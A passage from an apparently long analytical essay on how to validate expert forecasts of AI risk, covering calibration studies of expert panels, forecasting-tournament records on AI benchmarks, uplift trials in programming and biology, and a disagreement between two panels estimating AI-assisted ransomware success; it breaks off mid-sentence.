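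A later review, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts and found much the same. About three quarters of the experts failed the test at the 5% level.

The exact share of experts who pass depends on the statistical test. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, scored the same 530 people with five tests. They found that 27% passed the standard test, while the share passing the others ranged from 17% to 62%, depending on the test and the curve the analysts drew through each expert's percentiles. The most lenient tests give little weight to the ends of the distribution, where overconfidence appears. The ends matter most for estimates of rare, severe harm, so the stricter results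 are more relevant to those estimates. Far more true values fell in the experts' extreme intervals than should have, regardless of the test.

Experts on the same panel differ enormously in calibration. One of the 33 studies asked nine specialists what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes region of North America. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, although all nine had strong credentials. About four-fifths of the 33 panels had at least one expert who scored above 0.05, so a typical panel contains someone with good calibration, but the organisers can't tell who without a test.

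*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the subjects in the collection, several of which are close to AI misuse. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives results for two of them. In a study of terrorism, the top-ranked of seven experts had a calibration score of only 0.02. In a study of how people respond to different doses of biological weapons agents, the top-ranked expert scored 0.31. The top-ranked expert on underground gas pipes scored close to zero, so the gap between the terrorism and biological weapons scores may not mean that experts do better on biology than on human behaviour.

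Panels do much better than their individual members. When analysts gave every expert equal weight and averaged the full probability distributions, the combined distribution scored above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 20 to 30, the combined distribution covers both, so it contains many of the values that individuals miss. Averaging helps only when the experts' errors differ, because if every expert's estimate is too low, the combined estimate will be too low as well.

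The averaging method also matters. Suppose two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combinations made this way failed at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake in their risk models by taking the values for each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert, which amounts to averaging the distributions with equal weights. An AI risk panel that averages its members' bounds is likely to produce a range that is too narrow.

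### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights are based on experts' scores on the seed questions, so they almost always look better than equal weights when tested on those same questions. Testing on the target quantities would be fairer, but these rarely become known, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the combined panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they repeated the test 45 times and averaged the results.

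Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored better in 42 of 49 studies, which would be extremely unlikely by chance.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, but the performance-weighted panels were more informative. Performance weights therefore don't help someone who only needs a panel's ranges to contain the truth often enough. In the Great Lakes study, performance weights gave all the influence to two of the nine experts. The median estimates hardly changed, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

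Earlier tests had mixed results. They removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the panel on the missing question. Colson and Cooke report that one researcher found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. They also report that another team found an advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference in 40. Cooke argues that removing questions one at a time biases the test against performance weights.

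Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%. The panel therefore gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast of heads to 32%, so the panel looks worse than it is whichever flip is removed.

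The bias is real, but Cooke developed the classical model and co-wrote both large reviews, so more tests by people with no stake in it would be useful. For AI risk, the results on individual experts matter more than the choice of weights. Most specialists who had never seen their own calibration scores would have been wrong to trust their 90% ranges.

### Feedback and the study of political experts

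People in some professions can be very well calibrated. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained roughly 30% of the time. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and learn the result within a day or so, and people seldom disagree about whether it rained. They also have good physical models, so feedback probably doesn't fully explain their calibration.

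Political experts have few of these advantages. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Over roughly two decades they gave more than 80,000 probabilities, many of them on whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened. Specialists did hardly any better on their own region or subject than on others they followed only in the news.

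Political forecasters, unlike rain forecasters, can often defend a failed forecast by saying that it was nearly right or will come true later. Tetlock's later work suggests that political events can still be forecast with some skill. His Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, partly by picking out a small group with outstanding records from more than 3,000 volunteers. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving zero weight to 98% of the participants.

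Experts on AI risk get fast feedback on only part of what they estimate. Someone who predicts how the next model will do on a hacking benchmark may have the answer within weeks, but gets no such feedback on how often criminal groups fail to get their malware working. Colson and Cooke also warn, following earlier work, that there may be no predictive expertise where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The number of groups that decide to attack is one such outcome. An expert could be well calibrated on the malware step and poorly calibrated on the number of attackers, so a single score for the whole risk model could be misleading.

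### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

The main objection to the classical model is that an expert who does well on seed questions may not do well on the target questions. Seed questions need answers that can be checked, so they tend to be about the recent past or the near future, under familiar conditions. Target questions about AI concern new technology, future years or unprecedented harms. High scores might also come from luck or from happening to know the subjects the organisers picked.

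Cooke and colleagues answered the part of the objection about luck. If differences between experts were only noise, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer. So for each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times, giving each "scrambled expert" a mixture of different people's answers. They then compared the real panels with the scrambled ones.

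If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of the scrambled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. The best experts on the real panels also scored higher, and the worst scored lower, than shuffling was likely to produce. Some experts are better calibrated than their colleagues, although the researchers estimate that there may have been no real differences in about one study in five.

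But both the shuffling test and cross-validation use only seed questions. An expert who knows a lot about the seed topics would do consistently well in both and could still be badly wrong about the target questions. Only outcomes for the target questions could rule this out, and the method exists because those outcomes are rarely available.

There is evidence that skill does not carry over when the questions are too different. In early work, Cooke found that experts did no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their results on such questions did not predict how well they did in their own field. Defenders of the method therefore argue for seed questions close to the target. The finding also means that a panel's excellent score on questions about last year's cyberattacks may be little evidence that its probability of a catastrophe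 in 2050 is accurate. In one large forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk.

Defenders can reply that equal weights don't avoid the problem, because organisers who skip the test still assume that their experts can estimate the target, with less evidence for it. That is a fair answer to someone who would rather use untested experts, but not to someone who doubts that anybody can estimate the target at all. A good seed score is therefore only modest support for an expert's ranges, but a bad one is a strong warning about them, because the target questions are usually harder.

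### Seed questions for AI risk

Colson and Cooke recommend questions that are closely related to the target, have a precise meaning, and have answers the experts can't look up. The answers can come from unpublished data, reports due out shortly, or unusual subsets of existing data. In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions were about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, and government agencies published the answers after the interviews.

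For the ransomware scenario, seed questions could cover each step separately.

| Quantity in the risk model | Possible seed question | Main difference from the real quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that phishing works | What share of a company's 2,000 employees will click on the link in its next phishing exercise? | The company's own staff wrote the message |
| Chance that the malware works | In a trial now under way, how many of the 200 people with AI help will get the test program running undetected? | The participants are volunteers |
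| Chance of reaching the goal after that | In what share of the cases that a security firm handled last quarter did defenders stop the attack before any files were locked? | The firm sees only the cases that clients bring to it |
| Effect of a more capable model | What share of the tasks in a hacking benchmark will a newly tested AI system solve? | Nobody is defending the test systems |

Lorenz and Fritz show how to build many questions like the last one. They took three hacking benchmarks with published results for 10 to 23 AI agents, hid one result at a time, and asked language models to estimate it from the others. The questions are not trivial, since guessing the average of the remaining results would be wrong by 12 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Human experts could answer similar questions, but the organisers would need new or unpublished results, since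 anyone can look up the published ones.

Benchmark questions are easy to produce, so organisers may use nothing else. A panel could then score very well just by knowing which AI models are strongest, which is only a small part of knowing whether a gang will get past a company's defences. Questions from trials are better for testing estimates of uplift. In the Great Lakes study, the experts also had to estimate what would have happened if the invasive species had never arrived, and no seed question could test that. A randomised trial includes a group without AI, so its organisers can ask experts to predict the difference between the groups and later score the answers.

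The answers to the questions should also depend on different factors, because the calibration score assumes that the true values fall into the four intervals independently. Organisers can use questions about a mix of AI systems, kinds of attack, countries and periods. They should withhold the answers until the expert has finished, because an expert who sees several misses in a row will start to give wider ranges. The test is meant to measure the ranges the expert would give without that feedback.

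Ten seed questions are enough to expose extreme overconfidence, but twenty or thirty would be better. Each panellist in the ransomware study gave 50 estimates, so twenty seed questions would add 40% to their work. The organisers also have to find and check the questions. Cooke and colleagues report that in a 2018 study of ice sheets, agreeing on the best seed questions often took longer than writing them. This is considerable extra work, but without it a risk model would rest on thousands of estimates from people whose calibration nobody has measured.

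### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

Murray and colleagues used a quicker test to see whether a specialist's review would catch mistakes in their estimates of risk without AI. They planted three false probabilities, with matching rationales, among twelve, and a cybersecurity expert objected to all three. They conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

The result reflects well on that reviewer. Someone who objected to three of the twelve estimates at random would pick exactly the three false ones only once in 220 attempts. The false reasons did not persuade the expert, who was evidently reading critically and had their own views on the numbers. But three successes don't rule out a high failure rate, because a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The number of objections to the nine genuine estimates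 also matters, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error.

One reviewer's result also can't show how reviewers in general would do, especially since calibration varies so much within panels. To reject the possibility that one reviewer in ten would fail the test, Murray and colleagues would need 29 reviewers to take it and all pass. The result also depends on the size of the errors. Most specialists would probably notice if someone changed 25% to 80%, but they could easily mistake a change from 25% to 35% for a difference of opinion.

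Most importantly, the expert compared the numbers with their own beliefs, so the check can't expose an error that the expert and the team share. If both think a probability is 25% when it is really 50%, the expert would object to the correct figure.

A better version would use several reviewers, planted errors of different sizes, and some quantities with known answers. The team could send out ten success rates from unpublished trials, some correct and some altered, and see whether reviewers move the altered figures towards the truth and leave the correct ones alone. Before seeing the team's figures, the reviewers could give their own 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the same ten quantities, so that the session also produces a calibration score.

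## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

Others can score experts' dated forecasts about AI once the dates pass, much as organisers score answers to seed questions. The record so far covers only a few years and includes forecasts of how well AI systems would do on standard tests, how much they would help people with real work, and how soon they would reach abilities that experts consider dangerous.

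### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the period to 2100. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

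By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, including four about well-known tests of AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
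| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

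The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change does well on such questions but would have been badly wrong about the AI tests. A good average score over mixed questions can therefore hide large errors on the questions that matter most for AI risk.

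Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat extrapolating the recent trend. Someone validating an AI risk estimate can use trend extrapolation as a minimum standard, because if a panel can't beat it, its members' knowledge has not measurably improved the forecast.

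### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

The two groups disagreed much more about the distant future. The median domain expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

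Participants' accuracy in forecasting the near future did not help to choose between such views. The Institute compared their accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of long-term risk.

This result means that nobody can use the tournament's accuracy scores to tell whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk. Short-run skill may still be relevant, for two reasons. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so someone could earn a good score through sound judgement about energy prices and nuclear weapons. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens any correlation.

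The experts gave higher probabilities both to rapid AI progress and to extinction. Taken alone, the results on the AI questions support their view of how fast AI would improve. But an extinction estimate also depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could control them, which none of the four tests measured.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute began a larger and more frequent survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers, and the organisers chose them partly because governments were likely to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later,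 but surprising results have already come in for a few.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts, collected in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts could already take the Olympiad gold medal into account. Those with low forecasts argued that competition problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

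AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about a year later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs the day after its release.

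The question has not formally resolved, because it requires a report from the Clay Institute, whose prize rules include a two-year wait after publication. If the wait delays that report, the question for 2027 will resolve as "No", and the experts' 10% forecast will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The same forecast would receive 0.81 if it were scored on whether AI had solved a problem by then.

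Some panellists had taken the rule into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The forecasts for 2030 are therefore a better guide to what the panel expected of AI. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for that date and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the question resolves as "Yes", the first group will have given that outcome at least five times the probability that the second group did.

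Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The Navier–Stokes solution came from a rival company about 20 months after he spoke, so he was nearly right about the timing. A panel that discounts company leaders' statements as publicity may also discount what those leaders know about unreleased models, although one good prediction doesn't show that they are reliable forecasters.

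Experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

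Luck could account for part of the jump in the record score. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The experts' forecast of the record score was still too low, because later results can't lower a record.

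In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest "time horizon" that the research nonprofit METR would measure by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete 80% of the time. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed. Most of the increase that the panel had expected over eight months happened in under three weeks.

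Forecasters have begun to raise their estimates of AI's impact. A panel of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose forecasts in the 2022 tournament had been further from the AI results than the experts', made the larger revision.

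### A group that expected rapid progress

Not every group of forecasters has underestimated AI on standard tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media, and the group was unusually confident in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

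| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
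| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on one. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of exercises that the malware workshop used to describe its imagined models. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. An error like this can make a risk estimate wrong for a particular year. If experts believe that a model that masters Cybench would raise a gang's chance of success to 50%, and the model arrives a year earlier than they expected, their estimates for that year will be too low even if the 50% is right.

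The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI was judging its own models, and raising a rating early or late would change the score even if the danger were the same.

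The clearest failure was on revenue, where even these enthusiasts expected about half the true figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, but Epoch AI calculates that a forecaster who started from the right value and assumed threefold growth would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. The enthusiasts overestimated public concern, expecting it to be three times as high as it was.

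### How many surprises are there?

When scores on several benchmarks exceed the forecasts, they are only partly independent evidence that experts underestimate AI, because the benchmarks test the same few models and a general improvement raises most of the scores together. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly related to those on three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of ability. Someone who misjudged that level in 2022 would have been wrong about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad for the same reason.

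How strongly the tournament results favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. Both groups would look badly miscalibrated, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. If instead one trend drove all four results, so that any advance large enough to win the gold medal would also produce the other three scores, the chance of all four equals the chance of the gold medal. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the factor in the experts' favour falls to less than four.

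The truth lies somewhere between these cases. The calculation is rough because it uses group figures, and no single person held exactly these views. Still, it changes the assessment of the experts, whose record on these four tests could be ordinary bad luck. A calibrated forecaster would see an 8.6% event about one time in twelve. The superforecasters' result, at 2.3%, is harder to attribute to bad luck.

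A standard formula shows why adding more benchmarks helps so little. If the errors on n forecasts are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, then for estimating the average error they are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.7, four benchmarks are worth 1.3 independent ones, ten are worth 1.4, and even a thousand are worth no more than 1.43. Nobody has measured the correlation for these panels, and it is probably lower for tests that need very different skills. A validator who doubts that it is high can look at the individual forecasters and check whether those who were too low on one benchmark were also too low on the others.

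The panellists of late 2025 knew how AI had surprised people since 2022 and could have adjusted, yet their forecasts were again too low on programming and probably on mathematics. This repeated error is better evidence of a lasting tendency than ten more benchmarks from 2022 would be. However, the people in Epoch AI's survey came close on most benchmarks in 2025. The record therefore supports the claim that members of particular panels were mostly too cautious about AI test scores, but not a rule that forecasters always underestimate AI.

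### Forecasts of how much AI helps people

Experts have made large errors in the opposite direction about how much AI improves people's work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

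| Who estimated | Expected change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| The 16 programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| The 16 programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The tasks took longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but all the forecasts were well outside it. The outside experts had a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. After months of work, the programmers still believed that AI had made them faster.

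Their predictions of how long each task would take did correlate with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with AI and without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about the difference AI would make, which is what an uplift estimate requires.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result widely. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were large and had strict quality standards. People who work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time even in early 2025.

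AI's effect on programmers' speed may also have changed within a year. METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

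METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The original forecast of a 24% time saving was wrong for early 2025, but it could be right, or even too low, for the tools of a year later.

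Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve this problem. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work about twice as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and it found that AI slowed down participants who believed they were faster. Both results could be correct, because the survey respondents were a different group and value is not the same as speed. METR staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the trial.

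### Who came closest on the laboratory trial

Forecasts of the Active Site trial were also too high. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had the largest errors.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
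| Trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on the effect of AI. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The virologists' figure is closer to the trial's measured ratio and to the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated from pooled data for a typical task. A ratio of two medians is a crude summary of a group's beliefs, and the trial's ratio is very uncertain. Even so, the best panel for estimating a novice's chance of success may not be the best for estimating how much AI changes it. Risk modellers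 should decide which of the two they need to estimate before choosing experts by their record.

These errors happened while AI was doing better than expected on written biology tests. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The laboratory trial suggests several reasons why this ability didn't carry over to practical work. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Participants also grew less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them. In the separate study of computer-based problems, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities even on tasks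 that needed no laboratory skill.

### From capability to harm

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. When the experts assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

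The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, models had already done so. The median respondent was therefore wrong by at least several years about a present fact in or near their own field, which they could in principle have checked.

A model passing the test doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts had imagined several abilities together when they gave that estimate, and passing one test doesn't show that models have the others. They may also have pictured the world of the 2030s, when a model that could match the virologists would probably be better at everything else too. A model that passes the test early may be narrower than the one they had in mind, in which case their estimate doesn't apply to it.

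The later survey by Parry and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the simple reading. Its respondents answered after models had passed the virology test, and their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was 0.3%, which shows no sign of a fivefold rise. The comparison is loose because they were different people and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them learned that AI had given novices in the trial no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of them evidently thought that the trial measured a small part of the danger.

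An expert can be too low about ability and too high about harm at the same time. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that models will pass the virology test next year, and puts the annual risk at 1.5% if they do and 0.3% if they don't. Their overall estimate is

0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%

The models then pass the test, which shows that the expert badly underestimated the technology. The expert's 1.5% risk estimate could still be too high, if the true risk with such models is 0.4%, or too low, if it is 3%. The test result is the same in either case, and rejecting the 1.5% estimate directly would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

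The evidence from people using AI suggests that in 2025 its abilities translated into practical effects less than many experts thought. That may change, and it probably differs between fields. The novices in the laboratory had to find the right advice and then carry it out by hand. The AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026 completed hacking challenges with little human guidance, so their success depended much less on a person's skill. A panel that overestimated what chatbots would do for novice biologists could therefore underestimate what agents will do for criminal hackers. If it lowered all its estimates because of the first error, it would make the second one worse.

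## What agreement and disagreement among experts can show

People often judge an expert estimate by whether other experts agree with it. In the malware workshop, Murray and colleagues divided the participants into two groups, which answered the same questions separately and gave very different answers.

### Two panels and one question

The organisers invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI, and seven stayed to the end. They worked in two groups because panels of more than five people tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. The organisers put people from the same organisation in different groups, and each group included people from both the public and private sectors. Both groups got the same materials, baseline (25%) and amount of time. The organisers removed answers from two people who had misread the question. The published estimates for the three hardest exercises come from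 three people in Group A and two in Group B.

The table gives each group's average final estimate of the criminals' chance of success. Lorenz and Fritz, who later asked language models the same questions, calculate that the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

| Hardest exercise the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
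| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would supply much of what they lack. They also thought the hardest exercises came close to real malware development. Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles, whereas a real attacker must handle many connected problems at once. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work.

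Both groups had the same information about the model, so more benchmark scores of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter for real-world use. An uplift study of the malware step would test Group B's argument directly.

Either group on its own would have looked close to a consensus. On the hardest exercise, the final answers in Group A were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both people in Group B said 38%. Some of this agreement came from discussion. On the fourth exercise, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% at first and from 55% to 60% at the end, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. The groups were so small that other experts might have produced a smaller gap, but the spread of answers within one panel was still a poor guide to a second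 panel's answers.

### What a gap proves

If a and b are two estimates of a quantity whose true value is t, their errors must add up to at least the distance between them:

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|

The two groups' errors add up to exactly the gap between their estimates if the true value lies between them, and to more if it lies outside. The larger error is therefore at least half the gap. Over the five exercises, the groups' average errors must add up to at least 16.6 points, so at least one group was off by 8.3 points or more on average. On the hardest exercise, at least one was off by 16.8 points or more.

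We can reach this result without knowing the true value, but it doesn't show which group was wrong. If the true chance on the hardest exercise was 40%, Group B was nearly right. If it was 70%, Group A was nearly right, and if it was 90%, both groups' estimates were much too low.

The groups may have been answering different questions. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions, so each group might have been right about the situation it had in mind. But a risk model needs one number for one situation, and whichever situation the modeller chooses, at least one group's answer differs from the true value by at least half the gap between the groups' answers.

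For small probabilities, ratios are more informative than percentage points. If one estimate is r times the other, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √r or more. The median estimates of experts and superforecasters for extinction caused by AI differ by a factor of eight, so at least one median is wrong by a factor of about 2.8 or more.

A large gap does not show that the average of the two estimates is wrong. If m is the midpoint between a and b, then

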